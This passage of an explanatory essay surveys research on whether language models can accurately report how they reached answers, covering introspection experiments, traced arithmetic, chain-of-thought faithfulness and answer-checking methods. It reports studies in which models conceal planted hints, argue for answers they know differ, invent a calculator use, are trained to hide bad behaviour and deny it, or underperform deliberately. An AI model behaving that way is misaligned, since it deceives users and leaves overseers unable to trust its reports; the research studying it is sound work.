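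They then asked whether accurate reports rely on the same internal parts as the decisions. In 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to reporting and to deciding. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This is evidence that the preferences behind the choices also produced the accurate reports.

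The scores of the two groups overlap. If both followed bell curves with the published spreads, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore an inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues therefore say that the method can distinguish groups but not individual models. The method also does not show whether a particular report is accurate.

This experiment is more relevant to substitution than the injections are, because it concerns what counted in a decision. A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash has given much weight to distance and little or none to the need for the car. If it could report those weights, a user might spot the problem even if the model did not. But the reports in the experiment were averages over 24 prompts about stable preferences that the model had learned from many examples. They don't show that a model can report what drove one fast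 answer to an unfamiliar question.

### Why substitution may be harder to report than an injection

An injected concept stands out because nothing in the conversation accounts for it, but a substituted answer comes from ordinary processing. When a model gives Obama's birthplace as "Chicago", the answer is connected to Obama and is the kind of place the question asks for. In a model like Gemma, the features that promote "No" would probably stay active, and the model would report nothing unusual. Ferrara acknowledges that experiments that alter a model's internal states provide only indirect evidence about its undisturbed computation.

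The success of fine-tuning may not carry over either. In Ferrara's experiments, a linear probe could read an alteration from the later hidden states without error, so the model had a strong signal to learn from. For associated hallucinations, Cheang and colleagues' probes found only a weak signal, and their attempt to train LLaMA to refuse questions that lead to these errors mostly failed. A model might find a signal that a linear probe misses, but these results suggest that the main obstacle is that the signal is weak, not that the model can't put it into words.

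Substitutions that leave two answers in competition may be easier to detect. On the car-wash question, the purpose of the trip still affected the answer probabilities of models that relied mostly on distance. Researchers could adapt the dominance measure of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues to see whether "5 cents" and "10 cents" both appear in the hidden states of a model that gives the wrong answer. If both do, the model would at least have a conflict to report.

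The planted birthplaces and workplaces proposed earlier would allow a direct test. Researchers could train a model to flag its substituted answers about half of the invented people, then test it on the other half and on a different planted substitution, such as giving a person's employer when asked for their university. They would also need a classifier given only the questions, and some unusual prompts that led to skilled answers. If the model flagged the new substitutions, the classifier could not, and the model did not wrongly flag its skilled answers to the unusual prompts, then the model would be reporting something about how it had reached its answers.

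## How accurately models explain their own methods

A model can flag an answer as doubtful without explaining how it reached that answer. When users ask, models readily list the steps they took. These explanations belong to the third link, what a model can report. To check whether one is accurate, researchers need a separate record of the computation, and some of their most detailed records come from models doing simple addition.

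### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The Anthropic researchers who found the features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how it gives a fast answer to 36 + 59. Two groups of features work side by side:

- One group estimates the size of the sum. It combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" and arrives at "a sum near 92".
- The other group fixes the last digit. It combines "a number ending in 6" with "a number ending in 9" and arrives at "a sum ending in 5".

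The model then combines the two results and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too, and found the same two groups of features instead of the steps the model had described.

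They attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. A model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people carry the one. It learns to add as training adjusts its parameters to make right answers likely, and the resulting method need not match the explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's passers-by similarly explained their choice of stockings with reasons any onlooker could have given.

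The answer is still skilled, so a wrong account of a method is not evidence of substitution. The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, and it uses the same entries in very different texts. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicts the publication year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model relies on a regularity that holds for the question asked, much as the neonatal nurses relied on real signs of infection before they could name them.

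A fluent explanation is no evidence of skill either. The researchers also gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and it seems to have guessed. In another version, the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that the model worked backwards from the 4 and wrote 0.8 as an intermediate value because it would lead to that answer. When the problem required the square root of 0.64 instead, the model did take the step it described. All three explanations look like ordinary working, and only the tracing shows which one is true.

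### Do other models add in the same way?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In their account, a model represents each number by its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, together with a straight line. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle of 10, each step is 36°, so 36 + 59 becomes:

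6 × 36° + 9 × 36° = 216° + 324° = 540° = 360° + 180°
180° / 36° = 5

The sum therefore ends in 5. On the circle of 100, each step is only 3.6°:

36 × 3.6° + 59 × 3.6° = 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°
342° / 3.6° = 95

The large circle gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The small circles can correct that error. This resembles the division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one part computes the rough size and another computes the exact last digit.

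Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that the models use these codes. When they removed the circles and the line from the hidden state of a number, the models got worse at addition by about as much as when they removed the whole hidden state. The research company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism for dates. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* and the accompanying paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the model finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 back to February. Shifting the circles changed the month the model named, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and Goodfire calls its account incomplete.

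*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of computation as a "bag of heuristics". The researchers studied individual neurons, the single units inside an MLP, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They could match 91% of the most important neurons to a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the right answer, 158, gets the highest total score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour.

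The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be implementing one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules or decoding the answer from Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of 10. They mainly disagree about whether the parts form one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular codes as one piece of a more complicated mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat them as its core, but neither account includes carrying the one.

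Rules like these also show that a model can use easier questions without substituting them for the real one. "Is the result between 150 and 180?" is easier than "What is 226 − 68?", but the answers to enough such questions together determine the exact result. The model would be substituting if it relied on one rule alone, for instance by naming any familiar number in the right range.

Carrying may still play some part, especially in longer sums. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained linear probes that could read the carried values from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's hidden states as it added numbers of up to six digits. Dalton then swapped the carries in 64 pairs of problems where a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. In the fully trained model, one swapping method produced the predicted answer in 12.5%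 of cases, and another never did. The hidden states therefore contain the carry, but it is unclear whether the model uses it in that form.

Dalton also points out that most earlier studies of arithmetic left out sums with carries, so they may not have found the full mechanism. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku is also incomplete. The model's description of carrying the one doesn't match the traced features, but a fuller tracing could reveal something equivalent.

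### Influences that explanations leave out

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method after it had answered. When a model writes its reasoning first, the text can help produce the answer. Dalton gave reasoning written by one version of Olmo to the others, and all of them did better with the text from the fully trained version. But reasoning that helps can still leave out something else that influenced the answer.

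To test for such omissions, researchers usually plant an influence and compare the model's answers with and without it, a form of matched pair. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by rearranging answer options so that position favoured one of them. The models often chose that option, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes that their reasoning never mentioned the order. When the favoured option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

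Developers later trained reasoning models to write long deliberations before they answer, but these deliberations can omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than the reasoning that mentioned it.

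Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open models and found rates of acknowledgement from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When Young applied three ways of deciding what counted as an acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

Users may see hints acknowledged less often than these rates suggest, because many products hide or shorten the reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that final answers almost never mention a hint that the reasoning leaves out.

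The newest models with published figures include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on science questions that each could answer correctly in at least half of its attempts without a hint. Then they planted a wrong answer. Their measure is:

hidden influence = (share of questions on which the model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint) − (share on which it gives that answer with no hint present)

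For simple hints, hidden influence was 0.38 for GPT-5.5, the highest of the eleven models, and 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b. It fell close to zero for most models when they had to solve a puzzle to work out what the hint suggested. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed these harder hints, but almost always wrote that it was doing so.

A model that follows a hint has in a sense replaced the question with an easier one, which is what option the hint points to. The model sometimes detects the swap. Dhoot and colleagues also examined several training stages of an OLMo-3 model. At an early stage, it often worked out the right answer, stated that the planted answer was different, and then gave the planted answer anyway. At a later stage it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to build an argument for the planted answer and present that answer as its own.

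These tests measure what models volunteer, so an omission doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. But asking directly may not be enough to get it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested whether Qwen3-8B could predict if removing a hint would change its answer. The model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the answer changed in about half the cases.

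### Training models to give better explanations

The same researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on such questions. For each one, they removed the hint, recorded what happened to the answer, and used the result as the correct explanation. A second task asked what the model would output if they replaced one of its internal states with a state from another sentence, for example from a sentence about Rome in place of one about Paris. A prediction counted as correct only if it gave both whether the output would change and what it would become:

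| What the explainer predicts about Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B with the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint | 9% | 83% | 58% |
| Effect of replacing an internal state | 5% | 64% | 54% |

Training improved the explanations a great deal, and Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained Qwen. When the task was to explain the effect of a hint, however, self-simulation could account for much of Qwen's advantage. A trained copy of Qwen can find out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. That gives it most of the explanation, even if it has no access to how the hint had its effect.

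A third task, describing what a model's internal features respond to, suggests that other models can share the advantage. Llama-3-8B described the features of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, as well as that model did (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100). Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. The researchers attribute the pattern to similarity between the models' hidden states, so a closely related model may have nearly the same access as the model itself.

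Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, which makes the original explanations out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested how much this matters with the same kind of hint question. Qwen3-8B's explanations followed its changed behaviour as long as at least 70% of the training labels matched its current behaviour. At 60% or less, the explanations matched neither its old behaviour nor its new behaviour.

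Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to report what counted in a decision. As in Atkinson and colleagues' later experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini first learned the random preferences of 100 fictional characters, here from 5,000 choices. Then the researchers trained them on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their own assumptions. The correlations between the reported weights and those implied by the models' choices were:

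| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences, by a model that never learned them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own assumptions, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own assumptions, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

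The first row shows that common sense could not have supplied the learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with people, whose highest correlation in similar studies is about 0.80. The last two rows are the most relevant to ordinary use, because nobody had planted those preferences, but they are also the easiest to explain without self-knowledge. If a model assumes that most people like a large flat, an outsider could guess both its choices and its report. The study did not check whether one model's reports matched the other model's choices equally well, so its results can't distinguish self-knowledge from common assumptions. The researchers also leave open whether the models introspect or learned to describe their choices by learning to make them.

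### Reports that generalize to new behaviour

The experiments so far trained models on one type of explanation and mostly tested them on the same type. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to report behaviour unlike anything in the training. They made hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one planted habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters, that makes any of these versions describe its habit when asked.

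Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models from an earlier project that involved some of the same researchers. That project had trained the models to behave badly and to deny it. An AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time when it could question a model through the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal states. The test compared the adapter with outside methods, but not with another model trained on the same examples. The researchers don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

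The adapter worked better on larger models and when it was trained on more categories of habits. In the Qwen3 family, 38% of responses correctly described new habits when the adapter was used on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 77% on one with 14 billion. On the 14-billion model, increasing the training categories from one to seven raised the rate from 20.5% to 64.4%. For AuditBench models of that size, the rate rose only to about 10% and then levelled off.

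The main weakness is false alarms, because the adapter often makes a model confess to habits from the training set that it doesn't have. In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, 33% of the responses reported some such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for other misbehaving models. If one model in ten were underperforming, and these rates held, a single report of it would be correct only about 19% of the time:

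0.1 × 0.33 / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

The adapter also worked less well on habits that a model had before the adapter's training. For two AuditBench behaviours, the rates of correct reports were 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviour afterwards, but 8% and 10% when the model had it from the start. Substitution would normally be present from the start, since it comes from a model's ordinary training.

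### The closest tests of reporting substitution

None of these studies set out to train or test reports of substitution, but two include cases that resemble it. For *Would this change your answer?*, researchers searched real conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min

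With a *max* of 10 and a *min* of 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, it made the error only once in 30. The renamed version serves as the control in a matched pair. Gemma seems to have answered the easier question of what range the names suggest.

The researchers used thousands of such cases to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The skill carried over to planted hints and to a new source of conversations. However, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the text of the conversation, so the predictions may need no inside information. Someone also has to propose the right edit, and a user who doesn't suspect the names *max* and *min* would not think of changing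 them.

Free-form explanations could identify the cause unprompted, but their results were mixed. After training, the larger model was right 68% of the time about whether a hint had caused its answer, up from 59%, while the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled strong models with confident claims that were often wrong.

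The other close case is in the training data for introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues trained 98 of the models to make a complex choice by a crude rule, such as always buying the cheapest home. Each problem offered several numbers to weigh, but the rule used only one, so the model in effect answered "Which is cheapest?" when the user had asked which home to buy. The researchers removed explicit mentions of the rule from the training responses, and the adapter learned to make the model state the rule.

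These reports describe a habit, and every example in such a model's training followed the same crude rule. The adapter therefore never had to distinguish answers that came from the rule from answers that did not. Researchers could test whether a model can do this by training it to use the rule for some homes and weigh all the numbers for others, then asking which method it used for a single answer. They would need to include cases where the cheapest home is also the best, because both methods then lead to the same choice.

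## Judging an answer by what the model had a chance to learn

Someone who can't rely on a model's account of itself can still judge its answer from outside, as Kahneman and Klein recommend for human intuition. Their two conditions are valid cues and an adequate chance to learn them. For a language model, checking these conditions means comparing the exact question with what training could have taught the model about it. This method uses no hidden states or self-reports, so it doesn't depend on any of the three links. It estimates how far to trust fast answers to a given kind of question, but it can't establish where any single answer came from.

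### Pretraining rewards matching the text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Few human experts get such prompt feedback. After each prediction, the training program computes a loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 30%. The loss is 0.51 if the writer's next word was "Canberra" and 1.20 if it was "Sydney". The program then adjusts the model to make the writer's word more likely, whether or not the writer was right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short article accompanying a research paper of the same name, notes that nobody labels the statements in pretraining text as true or false. The model sees only examples of fluent language.

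Pretraining therefore gives a model excellent practice at predicting what people write, but users usually want to know what is true. The two match on topics that writers mostly get right, such as capitals and spelling. On topics that writers mostly get wrong, more practice on the same text makes the model better at predicting the text but no more accurate about the facts.

### Wicked environments

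The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" if their feedback teaches the wrong lessons. The physician who spread typhoid while checking his own hunches worked in one. His feedback was quick and clear, and more practice would only have made him more confident. Kahneman and Klein think that people normally find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, except in wicked environments.

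Common misconceptions create similar conditions for a model. Suppose 80 of every 100 texts on a subject repeat a myth and the other 20 correct it. The model gets the lowest average loss by giving the myth a probability of 80%, and each further text that repeats the myth counts as confirmation. The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training text. It also cites evidence that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

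The comparison with the physician is inexact because he caused the outcomes he predicted, whereas a model in pretraining can't change the text it learns from. The comparison would be closer if a chatbot's mistake spread across the web and developers then trained a new model on those pages.

### Rewards for correct answers and for preferred ones

After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score determines which ones become more likely. For mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the score by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running tests. This is much closer to the feedback that builds human skill, because it depends on whether the answer is correct. But the score covers only the result, so a model that recites "5 cents" gets the same reward as one that solves the equation. Training can therefore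 strengthen a shortcut that works on the training problems.

For other questions, the score often comes from people's preferences between two answers, or from a model trained to predict those preferences. This feedback is informative when people can recognize a mistake. If they can't, they may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and if they share a misconception, the learning environment is wicked again. Preference training has still helped overall, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the methods that have reduced hallucinations.

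It may also make a model's probabilities harder to interpret. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI measurements reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. Even perfect calibration would not separate skilled answers from substituted ones, because it is a property of many answers together. A well-calibrated model could give "Chicago" a probability of 80% as the birthplace of someone born in Honolulu, as long as enough of its other 80% answers were right.

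### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues mainly argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this scoring. Under this rule, guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and admitting ignorance has none. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select models that guess.

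OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column, which is a separate calculation, subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older o4-mini wins on accuracy by two points but makes almost three times as many errors.

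Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. To discourage answers with less than a chance *t* of being right, the test would give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure should decline:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often when the stated threshold was higher, but they were still far too sure of their answers, even though they had been told the penalty for an error. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

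A better scoring rule can discourage only guesses that a model can recognize as guesses. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA was about as confident in its associated hallucinations as in its correct answers, so it would keep giving those hallucinations even if it followed the scoring rule perfectly.

### How often the training text gives a fact

The second condition, the opportunity to learn, can be partly measured by counting relevant training documents. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues linked trivia questions to the documents in models' training data that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. The more such documents there were, the more often the models answered correctly.

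More recently, Cheang and colleagues used a less direct measure, a person's Wikipedia page views, as a stand-in for the number of documents. LLaMA answered correctly about 5% of the time for the least-viewed people and 52% for the most-viewed. The share of errors that were associated hallucinations rose from about 1% to 29%. More text about a person makes a right answer more likely but the remaining errors harder to detect.

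Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration and should be close to 0 after pretraining. Suppose there are 100 million examples and 20% of them are singletons:

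0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.18

The model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of everything seen so far has appeared only once, roughly a fifth of what comes next will be new. A model that imitates its training text will often give a date for those new cases too, because people who write about birthdays usually state one. The bound applies to pretrained models, and later training can teach a model to decline to answer.

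Country capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that models are notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, even though real titles also tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in reference lists and in announcements. They suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store such details than a database.

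### Fractionated expertise

A count for a whole subject can mislead, because skill often covers only part of it. Kahneman and Klein took their idea of fractionated expertise partly from a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experienced people perform well and others in which they perform badly. He put livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters on the first list, stockbrokers and court judges on the second, and nurses, physicians and auditors on both. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

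Such a boundary causes overconfidence when someone applies real knowledge to a task it doesn't fit. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell its products may then feel qualified to say whether its shares are underpriced. Feedback on short-term judgments is frequent and often favourable, while feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous.

A model's skill can end in places that no human profession would suggest. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, with no room for reasoning, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Spelling is perfectly regular and appears in every document, so the environment is about as valid as an environment can be. But the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters, so it had read the word many times without the chance to learn what a child learns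 from seeing it written. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

Many models share some boundaries. In the records behind *Generalized Correctness Models*, accuracy varied little between models in ten exam subjects. In those subjects, one model's results are a reasonable first guess at another's.

### Three questions

The two conditions lead to very different advice on three questions that look equally short. The second question is about an invented senator who spent a long career in Chicago but was born in Peoria, also in Illinois.

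| Question | Do cues predict the answer? | Has training covered this exact question? | Trust in a fast answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Yes | Very often, and the texts agree | High |
| Where was the senator born? | Yes, in the few texts that mention it | Rarely | Low |
| What will this share cost next month? | Hardly at all | It can't have been | None |

Suppose the training data contains 5,000 documents about the senator, of which 4,000 mention Chicago and five say that the senator was born in Peoria. The model is an expert if we judge it by topic, but it has had only five chances to learn where the senator was born, and 4,000 chances to learn a different link between the senator and a city. All of these documents may be true. The environment is valid, and the model lacks only practice at the question asked.

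A count like Kandpal and colleagues' would reveal the problem if it included the competing answer as well as the correct one. But counting shared mentions doesn't distinguish "was born in" from "worked in". If the senator had been born in Chicago, the same 4,000 documents would make the birthplace look thoroughly documented, even if only five of them mentioned the birth.

The question of Barack Obama's birthplace is less risky than it looks, because so many texts state the answer. The risk is greater when a person is well known but the fact in question is barely documented. Few users can count the texts that state a fact, but they can consider whether writers had much reason to mention it, and whether another answer of the same kind is more closely tied to the name. The same test works outside geography. A famous puzzle with one phrase changed is a new question on a familiar topic, which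 is why models recited the usual method when the two cars drove apart.

The share price fails the first condition, so no amount of training on past prices would help. A model can still be skilled at a related question, such as how much the price is likely to vary. Suppose a share costs $100 today and its price typically varies by 30% over a year. The typical variation over a month is then about 30% / √12, or 8.7%, which gives roughly a two in three chance of a price between $91 and $109. A model may well have learned this rule and could produce a sensible range if given today's price. If it instead names a single figure because the company has been in the news for its success, it has substituted a question about the company for the one about its share price.

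### Using a record of past answers

Developers can replace guesses about what a model had the chance to learn with a record of what it got right. The researchers behind *Generalized Correctness Models* graded the answers of eight models to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict from the question, the answer and the name of the model whether the answer was right. They compared its predictions with the probability that a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct:

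| Answers judged | Judge | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B's | Llama 3 70B itself | 79.8% | 0.58 | 0.200 |
| Llama 3 70B's | Trained predictor | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-32B's | Qwen3-32B itself | 87.0% | 0.86 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-32B's | Trained predictor | 87.1% | 0.88 | 0.029 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of being right and the actual share of right answers. The accuracy column makes every judge look good, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly and a judge that approved everything would also score about 78%. The AUROC better shows the gain, which is large for Llama. For Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model whose record the predictor had never seen, most of the gain is in calibration.

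If a developer tolerated 5% wrong answers, filtering with the predictor would let Llama answer 30% more of the questions than filtering by Llama's own confidence. This filter would take little compute, because the predictor needs only one quick pass per answer.

The predictor succeeds partly by using its own knowledge of the subject to give a second opinion. Its accuracy rose by about 7 points when the researchers let it see the chosen option as well as the question. A second opinion is least useful for associated errors, because a predictor that has also read 4,000 documents linking the senator to Chicago may well approve "Chicago".

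The record also has to match the questions. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the predictor trained on exam questions still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.90), but its calibration error rose to 0.105. Adjusting its scores with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031. A company would therefore need graded answers to its own users' questions, though perhaps not many. Most of the exam answers in the study were a paragraph long, and nobody has shown that the same predictor works as well on fast answers.

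### Asking again

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. It detects pure guesses well, because two random guesses at a date have only a 1 in 365 chance of agreeing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Repeated sampling is less good at detecting a wrong answer that comes from a strong association. If the association gives a wrong city a probability of 90%, two answers will both name that city 81% of the time, and five will all name it 59% of the time.

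Measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. Cheang and colleagues drew five answers to each question and measured how well agreement among them separated hallucinations from correct answers. For both LLaMA and Mistral, the AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones.

Kalai and colleagues tested a two-answer version on the four models from their scoring experiment. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined if they weren't. They report accuracy, and also accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the error rates follow by subtraction:

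| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. It removed only a third of Claude's errors. Claude had already declined a third of the questions without the check, so it may have already avoided many of the guesses that the check catches easily. One in four of the answers GPT-5 still gave was wrong. The model makes these errors consistently, as one would expect if they came from a strong association or a widespread misconception, but the study did not look into their causes. All four are reasoning models on their default settings, so these were not fast answers.

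### Comparing a fast answer with a reasoned one, and looking facts up

A user can also ask for an immediate answer and then for one with written reasoning. If the two answers differ, the fast one needs checking. This works for tasks that a model can do in steps but not in one pass, as when GPT-5.4 counted the w's in "waspbewwy".

Agreement between the answers with and without reasoning is weaker evidence. On familiar problems with a changed phrase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did equally badly with and without long reasoning, so comparing its two answers would have exposed few of its errors. Reasoning also can't supply a birthplace that the model never learned. It can help reveal that "Chicago" is where the senator worked, but only if it includes checking for that possibility.

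Looking the fact up doesn't depend on the model's memory, and Cheang and colleagues recommend external checks of this kind because hidden states are not enough. But users still have to decide which answers to check. Checking the ones the model is least sure of catches guesses but not associated errors. If LLaMA's users checked the less confident half of its correct answers and associated hallucinations, they would catch about 700 of the 1,406 errors, as many as by checking a random half. For such errors, it makes more sense to choose by the type of question and by how much harm a mistake would do.

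The search also has to be about the exact question. A page on the senator's career in Chicago looks relevant but confirms the association that caused the error. A search can't help when no answer is available, as with an unlisted birthday or next month's share price.

### Can a model apply these tests to itself?

Anyone could use this method on any model because it doesn't require introspection, so in principle a model could use it on its own answers. Asked where the senator was born, it could reason that the senator is known for work in Chicago, that texts about politicians mention offices more often than birthplaces, and that the first city to come up might be wrong. If this worked, it would give users a useful warning even if models, like people, have no inner marker for substitution.

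*Generalized Correctness Models* gives some reason to think that an outsider's reasoning is enough. After training on records of which of its answers were correct, Llama 3 70B predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, given the same training, was right about Llama's answers 78.2% of the time. The record helped, but Llama had no advantage in predicting its own answers. A developer could give a model such a record so that it wouldn't have to infer its strengths from what people have written about other, often older, models.

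The inference can also go wrong through substitution. A model that needs to judge how well its training covers a person's birthplace may instead judge how familiar the person is, which is easier. Claude 3.5 Haiku's safeguard against unknown names in effect relies on familiarity. In a related example from OpenAI, a model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows some has to work out how far its knowledge goes. Self-assessment is therefore hardest where expertise is fractionated, which is also where users need it most.

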